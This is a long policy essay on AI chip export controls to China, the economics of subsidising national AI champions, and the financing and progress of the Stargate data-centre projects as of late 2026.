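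Chips also reach China through smuggling, and the government partly depended on Nvidia's word about whether this was happening. A seller has less reason than its government to find out where its chips end up, because it has already been paid. Huang used to say he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On 1 December 2026 he testified before a House committee for nearly 12 hours, largely answering that he did not know or did not recall. Two days later he told senators that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

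### What the Chinese market is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That was about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, and *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) notes that this forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

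Nvidia's current sales to China understate what it has at stake there, because export controls keep them low. The $8 billion of quarterly sales that Nvidia expected to lose to the H20 restriction would be about 7% of its quarterly revenue today, and Chinese demand has probably grown since then. A Chinese chipmaker that grew without competition from Nvidia might also later compete with it in other countries.

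### How a sale changes the compute ratio

Suppose American companies have ten units of compute and Chinese companies have one. If Nvidia sells one more unit to China, Chinese companies have two and the ratio falls from 10 to 5. If that unit would otherwise have been one of the American companies' ten, the ratio falls to 9 to 2, or 4.5.

The sale lowers the ratio mostly by adding to the smaller side, which takes it from 10 to 5. Taking the chips away from an American buyer lowers it only from 5 to 4.5. To restore the ratio to 10, American companies would need 20 units, so the sale would have to lead to their getting ten more. Selling a tenth of a unit would lower the ratio only from 10 to about 9.1.

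This assumes that China would have no substitute for the Nvidia chips. If Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would have supplied the whole unit anyway, China would have two units either way, and the sale would not change the ratio. If Huawei could have supplied half a unit, the sale would lower the ratio from 6.7 to 5.

Published estimates put the ratio of American to Chinese AI computing capacity at around ten, though they measure different things. Abiri reported that the United States had about ten times China's capacity in early 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a study's forecast that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, a change Anthropic is campaigning for.

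Anthropic also cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which projects that Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures compare companies rather than countries, so they leave out Google's and Amazon's own chips, other Chinese chipmakers, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle or rent. Nvidia also sells many of its chips outside the United States.

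### How much lead the ratio buys

If compute were all that mattered, the ratio could be converted into a lead in months. Suppose the amount every lab uses doubles every six months. A ratio of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, so Chinese labs would reach today's American level in about 20 months. With a ratio of 5 they would need about 14 months, so selling that one unit would shorten the American lead by six months.

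Anthropic thinks the United States could lead China by 12–24 months if it acts against both evasion of chip export controls and distillation. But the gap between released models is much smaller, at under two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and about eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic attributes the small gap to the talent of Chinese researchers, loopholes in the controls and distillation. If it is right about the loopholes, closing them would widen the gap. But the gap may also be small because methods spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. In addition, American compute is split among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers, so no single American lab has ten times the compute of all its Chinese rivals.

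### The case for selling

Nvidia and David Sacks argue that the United States wins when the rest of the world uses American technology. Most AI developers learned to program Nvidia's chips with its software, CUDA, which works only on those chips. The more people use CUDA, the more tools they write for it, and the harder it becomes to switch to other chips. If Chinese labs had to switch to Huawei, their engineers would write those tools for Huawei's chips instead, and other countries might adopt those chips too.

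This argument is stronger than it was in 2022 because Chinese open-weight models have become popular. If their developers built them to run best on Huawei's chips, a company in Brazil or Indonesia using them would have a reason to buy from Huawei.

But Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips for China, let alone for export. Chinese labs may also stop buying from Nvidia whatever Washington does, since Beijing discourages them from depending on it. The argument applies more to the rest of the world than to China. Anthropic also wants other countries to use American AI, and it counts global distribution as one of the areas in which the US and China compete. Nvidia's objection is therefore stronger against the licence requirement for Indonesia, Brazil and the others than against a ban on sales to China, because the requirement puts obstacles in front of buyers who might otherwise become long-term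 customers.

Nvidia's supporters also say that sales to China pay for research, but the company is not short of money for research. In the October quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, nearly twelve times its sales in China. The argument would be stronger for a smaller chipmaker.

The remaining argument for allowing sales is that each chip Nvidia sells in China replaces one that Huawei would have sold. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales only add to China's total. The argument works only if Huawei has unsold chips, or if the prospect of competing with Nvidia makes it invest less.

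### The case for withholding

Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing AI. Labs need it to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that lead to better methods. An advantage in chips can therefore lead to an advantage in methods, and Anthropic expects this effect to grow as AI systems do more of the research. On this view, a country that sells its chips also gives up some of its research advantage.

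The best evidence that export controls constrain Chinese AI companies comes from their own executives. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese labs say that a shortage of compute is a chief constraint on their models and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of access to the controlled American chips as "huge, really huge". These executives could be making excuses for falling behind or pressing Beijing for more support, but they have little to gain by contradicting the government's position that the controls are futile.

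Anthropic gains from the controls, but its claim about compute matters regardless of who makes it, and Nvidia's own customers spend heavily on compute. Others support controls because a slower rival would leave more time for safety work.

The weakness in Anthropic's case for export controls is the small gap between released American and Chinese models. If a tenfold advantage in compute has produced a lead of only a few months, the United States might lose little by selling some chips. But the advantage may take longer to show, since labs need time to build data centres and train models on new chips. In that case, the gap should widen over the next year or two as China's older Nvidia chips age.

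### What would settle the argument

The effect of chip sales on China's compute depends most on how fast Huawei can replace American chips. If Huawei's output really is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, Nvidia could match Huawei's whole year in about two weeks. At that rate Huawei cannot fill a large order that Nvidia turns down, so almost all the compute Nvidia sold to China would add to the country's total. Nvidia's output is growing fast, so a fall to 2% of Nvidia's output in 2027 would not mean that Huawei was shrinking. If Nvidia's output doubled, Huawei's would stay the same.

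China's progress depends on equipment as well as money. Anthropic points out that Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. It adds that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the controls, so they did not provoke the effort. The executive who called the effect of American chips huge also dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's self-sufficiency. But Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia suggest that some officials think imports hurt domestic chipmakers, which supports Nvidia's argument.

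A sale to China takes a chip from an American buyer only if chips are in short supply. There are signs of a shortage. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and it keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, although a company without close rivals could do that even if chips were plentiful. Making an H200 can also displace production of a newer chip, because both need high-bandwidth memory. A shortage has only a modest effect on the ratio between the countries, as the fall from 5 to 4.5 shows. It matters much more to American labs, which would have to pay more or wait longer.

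China's reliance on rented chips is the hardest factor to estimate because data-centre operators rarely disclose who uses their machines. If American companies had 10 units of compute and Chinese companies owned one and rented another half, the ratio of compute in use would be about 6.7 to 1, but counting only chips inside China would still give 10 to 1. In that case, enforcing the November rule could do more for the American lead than blocking a small sale.

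Renting chips to Chinese developers gives the American government more control than selling them, because an operator can cut off a customer, whereas a chip in Shanghai keeps working whatever the government decides later. That would be a reason to allow some rentals as a way of keeping Chinese developers on American technology. But a lab needs the chips only until it has trained its model. It can then copy the weights to China, and cutting off access will not get them back.

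### The defence bill in December 2026

In July 2026, lawmakers added three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing attacked the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Scott approved the three measures on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the full text was expected within days, but the bill was not yet law.

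| Measure | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls |

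The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell chips, so Nvidia could still sell it with a licence if it decided to resume sales. The MATCH Act is most relevant to how fast Huawei can grow. Without it, a ban on finished chips would give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy chipmaking machines and make their own chips.

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with the White House's support, to remove an earlier chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. In September 2026 Nvidia and its American rival AMD were again lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, asked Huang why he now seemed to support the bill after Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China were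 already at zero, so it had less to lose from the ban than a year earlier.

The Dutch lithography machine maker ASML has more to lose than Nvidia. It expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, roughly ten times Nvidia's current share. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

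## Whether subsidising national champions pays

Governments use export controls to hold foreign companies back, but they can also subsidise their own. A national champion is a company that a government supports because officials expect it to serve the country's interest. Economists have traditionally been sceptical of such support, since taxpayers pay for it and much of the benefit goes to foreign customers through lower prices. In the 1980s, some economists worked out an exception for industries with few companies and very high fixed costs. Training frontier models and making advanced chips both look like such industries.

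High fixed costs limit how many companies can make money in an industry. If designing an aircraft costs billions, the world may buy enough planes to repay one company but not two. The company that enters first can charge well above its costs without attracting a competitor. It earns a rent, which is profit above what it takes to keep capital and labour in the industry.

Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, illustrates the argument with Boeing and Airbus, which must each decide whether to build a 150-seat aircraft. He assumes that they would sell all the planes outside the United States and Europe, so each side's gain is its company's profit.

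| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing builds | Both lose 5 | Boeing earns 100 |
| Boeing stays out | Airbus earns 100 | Both earn 0 |

Boeing has a head start and commits to building first. Airbus would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100. Suppose instead that Europe promises, before Boeing commits, to pay Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. If both companies build, Airbus now earns 5 instead of losing 5, so it will certainly build. Boeing knows this and would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out. Airbus earns 100 from its customers and 10 from the subsidy. The 10 only moves from European taxpayers to a European company, so Europe is 100 better off, at America's expense.

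Europe has to promise the subsidy before Boeing commits. Otherwise, the same subsidy brings Airbus into a market that Boeing will not leave, and Europe loses 5. This makes the example hard to apply to AI, because the leading American and Chinese labs are already in the market. Each generation of models needs new spending, so a small lab could still drop out, but a subsidy to OpenAI is unlikely to persuade Google or Alibaba to stop.

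### Why it matters whether companies compete on quantity or price

Krugman was simplifying a model from Brander and Spencer's *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985), in which the companies decide how much to produce.

Suppose two companies in different countries sell the same product abroad. The price starts at 130 and falls by 1 for every unit they sell between them, and each unit costs 10 to make. Without subsidies, each company makes 40 units, the price is 50, and each country earns 1,600. If one government pays its company 30 per unit, that company expands to 60 units and its rival cuts back to 30. The price drops to 40, so the subsidising country earns less on each unit, but the extra sales more than make up for this. It earns 1,800 after paying for the subsidy, and the other country earns 900.

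The rival government has the same incentive. If each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both pay 24 per unit and each country earns only 1,152. In *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, Spencer and Brander similarly find that each country has a reason to subsidise research, but that the countries together do worse than if none did.

If companies compete by setting prices, however, a government should generally tax exports instead of subsidising them, according to Eaton and Grossman's 1986 paper *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*. A subsidised company cuts its price, its rival cuts in response, and the benefit goes to foreign customers. A tax pushes the company's price up, and its rival then raises its own.

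For example, suppose each company sells 120 units, minus 2 for each dollar of its own price and plus 1 for each dollar of its rival's, and extra units cost nothing to make. Each company charges $40 and each country earns $3,200. If one country pays its company a subsidy of $15 per unit, that company's price falls to $32 and its rival's to $38, and the country's earnings, net of the subsidy, fall to $3,008. An export tax of $5 per unit would instead raise the country's earnings slightly, to $3,214. The 25% fee that Washington set on H200 sales to China is a tax of this kind, although officials had other reasons for it.

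AI companies compete on both price and quantity. OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, much as Eaton and Grossman would expect. But labs also commit years ahead to chips and data centres, which limit how much they can sell. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that companies which build capacity first and set prices afterwards can reach the same outcome as companies competing on quantity. So subsidies for building capacity are more likely to shift rents than subsidies for cutting the price of each token.

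### Changing Krugman's example to fit AI

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the Boeing and Airbus example and keeps the rest.

| Change | What happens | Europe's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Airbus builds alone and earns 110, including the subsidy | 100 |
| Foreigners own 30% of Airbus | They receive 33 of the 110 | 67 |
| Europe has two such companies and subsidises both | Each earns 5, and the subsidies cost 20 | −10 |
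| America also pays Boeing 10 | Both build, and Airbus earns 5 | −5 |
| Boeing copies Airbus's work and saves 10 | Boeing can now earn 5, so both build | −5 |
| The aircraft has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 of damage in Europe | The expected damage is 100 | 0 |

Foreign ownership is the least serious of these problems. The subsidy would still pay off unless foreigners owned more than about 91% of the company, and a tax on profits would recover some of their share. The known Gulf stakes in American labs are far below 30%.

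The gain from a subsidy turns into a loss when a country's own firms compete with one another, as the American labs mainly do. Krugman points out that if a market can support four or five companies, new entrants will compete away nearly all the rent, and a subsidy then mostly lowers prices for foreign buyers. He quotes the economist Avinash Dixit's question, "Where's the rent?" For frontier models the answer is unclear, since customers switch and prices have been falling. The rent is easier to find at Nvidia, which has high profit margins but does not need a subsidy. Krugman's example leaves out domestic customers, though. American businesses buy a lot of AI, so part of the benefit of any price cut would stay in the country.

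Once Europe has committed to its subsidy, America loses 5 by matching it and nothing by letting Boeing stay out, so a government that cared only about profit would not match it. But if each government values having its own producer at 20 for reasons of security, matching the subsidy leaves America 15 ahead. Both governments then pay, and they keep two companies going in a market with room for one. Governments that see AI as a matter of security are therefore more likely to get into a subsidy contest than governments that see it as a business, and they could still think the subsidies worthwhile when both companies lose money.

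Knowledge leaks quickly in AI, as DeepSeek's fast follow-up to o1 showed. Leaks weaken the argument about rents, but they also support a different argument for subsidies. A company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself will spend too little on research, so a government may want to pay for more. Krugman stresses that such a subsidy benefits the paying country in particular only if the knowledge stays there. He thinks knowledge is most likely to stay when it spreads by personal contact, as in Silicon Valley. Knowledge of how to run a large training job may spread this way, but an open-weight model is available to everyone on the day of its release.

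How much harm a subsidy causes through unsafe systems depends on what would have happened without it. If Boeing would have built an equally dangerous plane and flown it over Europe, the European subsidy adds no danger. If the subsidy brings a second producer into the market, or makes one hurry, the extra danger counts against it. A government can reduce this danger by subsidising only companies that pass safety tests. The national calculation leaves out danger to other countries, which is a reason to distrust it.

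The example also leaves out the subsidy's effect on other domestic firms. Krugman notes that when a subsidised industry expands, it raises the price of workers and materials for everyone else, including exporters that may be earning rents of their own. A subsidised AI lab would compete with other domestic labs for the same engineers, chips and electricity, so Washington could help OpenAI partly by raising Anthropic's costs.

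### What past subsidies achieved

European governments subsidised Airbus in several ways. For example, Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, describes how the German government guaranteed German Airbus an exchange rate because airlines pay for aircraft in dollars. The guarantee was due to bring the company about 240 million marks in 1990.

In 1988 Krugman and Richard Baldwin simulated the entry of the first Airbus model, the A300. In the simulation, airlines gained from lower prices and American manufacturers lost profits, but whether Europe gained overall depended on the assumptions. In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated that prices rose by about 3.7% after the United States and Europe agreed to limit aircraft subsidies in 1992. This suggests that the subsidies had been helping buyers as well as manufacturers.

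Airbus survived and now competes with Boeing as an equal, so supporters of industrial policy count it as a success. Opponents of industrial policy point to decades of expensive conflict over the subsidies. American Compass, a group that favours industrial policy, attacks the economist Adam Posen for using the dispute as an argument against subsidising strategic industries. Both sides can be right, because a government can create a strong company and still spend more on it than the country gets back.

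The record in memory chips is similar. Baldwin and Krugman also simulated Japan's 16K memory chip industry and found that a protected home market was decisive in making Japanese companies strong exporters, but that protection cost Japan more than it gained because Japanese chip buyers paid higher prices. In their 1994 paper *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Peter Klenow measured how chipmakers' costs fell with experience. A company learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a competitor making one. It learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, which makes it hard for a government to keep the learning at home.

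China has used subsidies on a much larger scale. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur found that its support for shipbuilding after 2006 greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market, but also drew in many small, inefficient shipyards, which left the industry fragmented and with idle capacity. They concluded that subsidies for production and investment could be justified if the aim was market share, but that subsidies for new entrants were wasteful. In *Picking Winners?*, Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren found little evidence that subsidies to companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges went to the more productive ones or made the recipients more productive later.

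None of these studies is about AI, and most of them measure economic returns. A government that wanted shipyards for its navy might be satisfied with a result that an economist would call a waste.

### The American programme to export AI

The Trump administration supports American AI companies abroad through a programme that started with an executive order in July 2025. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. No package may include Chinese open-weight models.

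Seventy-eight groups applied, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33, including one led by the software company Salesforce (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. A further phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the whole package.

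Despite its scale, the programme hands out little money directly. American diplomats present the packages to foreign buyers, officials review the companies' export licences faster, and other agencies may consider them for loans. The call for proposals does not guarantee a licence or financing. IFP, an American think tank that supports the idea, describes the financial resources as modest and far too small to support the industry everywhere.

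Faster licences may be the programme's most valuable benefit, because the U.S. government keeps adding licence requirements. Part of a company's gain is therefore relief from an obstacle the government itself created. Permission to export can be worth a lot even without a subsidy. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), an agreement will let companies export tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips to Qatar.

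For taxpayers, the value of a subsidy depends on how many of the sales would have happened anyway. If nine in ten supported deals would have gone ahead without help, the government pays to support ten deals for each one it adds. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, recommended spending public money only on exports that the market would not have delivered, and concentrating on "swing markets" where companies underinvest. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worried that the government would simply approve deals that the industry wanted to make in any case.

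*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, also notes that American AI companies' global sales channels seem to work well already, so officials might claim ordinary sales as political wins. A deal that Microsoft or Nvidia would have made anyway is not evidence that American policy has worked.

Another old worry is that political influence will decide which companies get subsidies. Brander and Spencer's theory assumes that the government is trying to raise national income, and Brander's later survey of the field deliberately leaves out voting and lobbying. Krugman thought politics was the deciding consideration, because the companies that gain from a subsidy have more knowledge and influence than the many people who pay for it. He gave American policy on sugar and lumber as examples, and doubted that the Commerce Department could ignore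 special interests while writing detailed policy for many industries. The Secretary of Commerce now decides which AI packages serve the national interest, without a fixed scoring formula. GPPi thinks this allows cronyism, at least in theory.

The US government seems to be backing many companies rather than one. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, reported a plan to name more than two dozen champions and help them sell abroad. Backing so many is fairer and preserves competition, but the gain in Krugman's example depends on one company having the market to itself. The better argument for the programme is influence, since a country that builds its public services on American chips and models may find it hard to switch to Chinese ones.

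### Europe and China

In the American programme, a "National Champion Enterprise" is a *foreign* company that the Commerce Department allows to provide most of the hardware or the models in a package for its home country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, the French AI lab, which could supply the model for a package in France while American companies supplied the hardware. This would strengthen Mistral but leave it dependent on American suppliers.

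European governments also support their own industry. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. GPPi sees a trade-off between building up providers that are neither American nor Chinese, which costs more and for now means weaker models, and buying the best technology, which creates dependence. It also suggests that companies such as Nokia, Siemens and SAP could use the American programme to win projects worldwide.

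Taking rents from OpenAI or Google is a weak reason for Europe to support a lab, because that would require pushing one of them out of the market. A better reason is insurance against losing access to foreign models. When Washington's order took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, European businesses that relied on them had no say. In Krugman's example, Europe loses 5 if it pays Airbus to build a plane that Boeing also builds. The subsidy is still worthwhile if having its own supplier is worth more than 5 to Europe.

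Europe could easily overpay, though. Krugman describes how European countries each protected their own makers of telephone equipment, so no maker could sell to the whole European market and reach an efficient size. If France, Germany and Italy each backed their own lab, they might repeat this mistake with AI models.

China's largest effort is in chips. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The results are mixed. YMTC, a flash memory maker the fund invested in, came close to the technical frontier. But in 2022 the authorities opened corruption investigations into several people who had run the fund, and Chinese companies still make only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does.

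American export controls make the Chinese policy easier to defend, because a domestic chipmaker is insurance against a foreign government that can cut off supply at any time. If China could buy the best chips freely, a domestic chipmaker would be an expensive alternative. The controls also keep Huawei's strongest competitor out of the Chinese market, much as protection shielded Japanese memory chipmakers at home, and Beijing has added to this by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. Chinese AI labs are worse off because they have to train their models with fewer and worse chips, much as Japanese chip buyers paid for the success of Japan's exporters.

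### Where a champion could pay

Frontier models fit Krugman's conditions badly. Several strong companies compete in each country, their methods spread within months, and neither government is likely to let the other's companies drive out its own. A subsidy to one lab would mostly help its customers and hurt its domestic competitors.

Parts of the chip industry fit better. Only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Much of their knowledge is in the experience of their staff and suppliers, so it is harder to copy than a model that anyone can query. Taiwan's early investment in TSMC paid off, but that was one success among many attempts by governments. TSMC also started by making chips for other companies to sell, a business that hardly existed then. A government that wants to repeat this today has to back a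 company against TSMC, which would not stay out of the market as Boeing does in the example.

A government that wants insurance against losing access to AI should compare a national champion with cheaper options. It could keep copies of several open-weight models and enough chips to run them. This would protect hospitals and tax offices from losing access overnight and cost much less than training a frontier model. However, the models would be some months behind the best, and the government would still depend on others for chips.

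## Stargate and other company data centres presented as national projects

A government can help companies without subsidising them, by treating a private project as a national one. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced a $500 billion plan for AI data centres called Stargate. Beside him in the White House were Sam Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the American cloud company Oracle, as Nolan (2025) reported in *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*

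The companies' joint statement, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations. The companies promised that the project would "secure American leadership in AI" and provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies".

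Stargate's first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that also owns stakes in several American labs. Abu Dhabi was therefore the only government with money in a project presented as an American national one. Work began before the project was called Stargate. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, started in the second quarter of 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

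### What the companies had financed and built by late 2026

Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026), citing people involved, reports that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank disagreed within weeks about who would lead and what each would do. A year later their joint company had no staff and had built no data centres.

OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders refused to provide billions of dollars to a company that was losing billions a year. Oracle had better credit, so it was cheaper for Oracle to sign the leases and pass the capacity on to OpenAI. The two companies agreed on 4.5 gigawatts under this arrangement, and agreed to share any cost overruns or savings. At a site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI and SoftBank both wanted ownership. After long negotiations in Japan, SoftBank's energy company, SB Energy, got ownership, and OpenAI got a long lease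 and control of the design.

"Stargate" has since become OpenAI's brand for all its data-centre plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States, where one gigawatt could power about 750,000 homes. But the 10 gigawatts were capacity under signed contracts, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that 2 of them came from Amazon, which was not part of the White House announcement.

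Epoch AI estimated that month that far less was in operation, with 0.3 gigawatts at Abilene and none at the six other American sites. The table also includes the projects in Pike County, Ohio, and in Abu Dhabi.

| Site | Planned gigawatts | Owner or lead company | Progress in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | 0.3 running in April, the rest expected by December |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | First building due late in the year |
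| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Foundations in April, energy delays by September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | No power in July |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Foundations in April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Foundations in April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank | Some land cleared by April |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8, for the computers alone | SB Energy | Lease signed in August, first 0.8 due in 2028 |
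| Abu Dhabi | 1.0 | G42 | First 0.2 due by December |

Most of the $500 billion the companies promised is hard to trace, and the figure is a poor guide to what they will spend. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) puts the capital cost of the Milam site at $32.5 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. At the same cost per gigawatt, all seven sites on Epoch AI's list would come to about $250 billion. But Baxtel, a data-centre directory, estimates up to $500 billion for Pike County alone.

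Oracle announced in November 2026 that it had all the funding it needed for its current round of building for OpenAI, including money from its suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Two months earlier, Oracle had sent the developer of the New Mexico site a notice of force majeure, a legal claim that events beyond a party's control have disrupted a contract. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the notice to energy delays. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts as a stopgap, as Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*.

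### Sites abroad

OpenAI has also used the Stargate name abroad. It paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder. The main remaining foreign site is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster in Abu Dhabi and the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42, the Emirati company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls, leads the project. Oracle, Nvidia and the network company Cisco are partners.

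The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases of Stargate UAE across the country because of the war with Iran. They are also considering air defences and underground buildings. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. G42 said work was going as planned.

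Chips in Abu Dhabi give OpenAI more compute, but they are a weaker asset for the United States than chips in Texas, because the host government could cut them off and would have to help defend them. OpenAI is still becoming more involved there. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the company has made new agreements with the government and state investors, and has held talks with funds in the region about joining a $20–30 billion financing round.

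### Comparison with state projects

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a useful comparison because private companies did much of the work there too. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the government protected it against losses. The government owned the plant and everything it made. Apollo worked similarly. Congress provided about $25 billion, and companies such as Boeing and Grumman built rockets and spacecraft that belonged to NASA.

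China's best-known state plan for data centres is the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which began in 2022. The government chose eight regions as national computing hubs, several of them in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper, and encouraged companies to build there.

| | Stargate | Manhattan Project | East Data, West Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | Companies, their lenders and investors, including an Abu Dhabi fund | American taxpayers | State telecoms companies, governments and private cloud companies |
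| Who owns it? | Mainly Oracle, SoftBank and site developers, with OpenAI as tenant | The federal government | Whoever built each data centre, often a state company |
| Who decides? | The companies, subject to permits and export rules | The president and the Army | The state chooses the regions, and companies plan most individual sites |
| Who may use it? | OpenAI and its customers | The government | Public bodies and paying customers |
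| Who bears the loss? | Owners, lenders and, in Ohio, Nvidia | American taxpayers | State companies and local governments, and private owners for their own sites |

Stargate differs from the Manhattan Project in every row of the table. The Chinese programme has features of both, which fits Transformer's report that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. The programme may also be smaller than the American companies' plans. In August 2024 Chinese officials said that direct investment in the hubs was about 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion), and that the total was more than 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) including other spending they credited to the programme.

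OpenAI did not need the government's agreement to change its plans for the Abilene data centre. It had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts, then chose to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900-megawatt site. The change mattered to both companies but made little difference to how much compute the United States would have.

OpenAI also decides how the computers are used. Neither the joint statement of January 2025 nor the Ohio announcement (OpenAI, 2026) reserves any capacity for the government. In Ohio, OpenAI expects to use the computers for training and for its products, and to "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory", a lead that is largely over other American companies.

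Private companies would bear most of the losses if the plans failed, unless the government rescued them. In Ohio, OpenAI starts paying for each part of the campus only when that part is ready. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. Nvidia would make up any shortfall from selling the site, up to $105 billion. It has an obvious reason to offer this, since the campus will use only its chips.

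### What the national label brings the companies

Help with power is probably the most valuable kind. At the White House event, Trump promised to use emergency declarations to speed up construction and to let the companies generate their own electricity. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait to connect a data centre to the grid in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility had stopped taking requests. Several Stargate sites are therefore building their own gas plants.

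In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department had already listed 16 of its sites as possible locations, including the former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. The department announced a partnership there in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. SB Energy is building partly on private land and partly on land the department controls. The plant enriched uranium for American defence from the 1950s, so a private company is now taking over the site of an actual state project.

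The US government also exempted chips for American data centres when it put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026.

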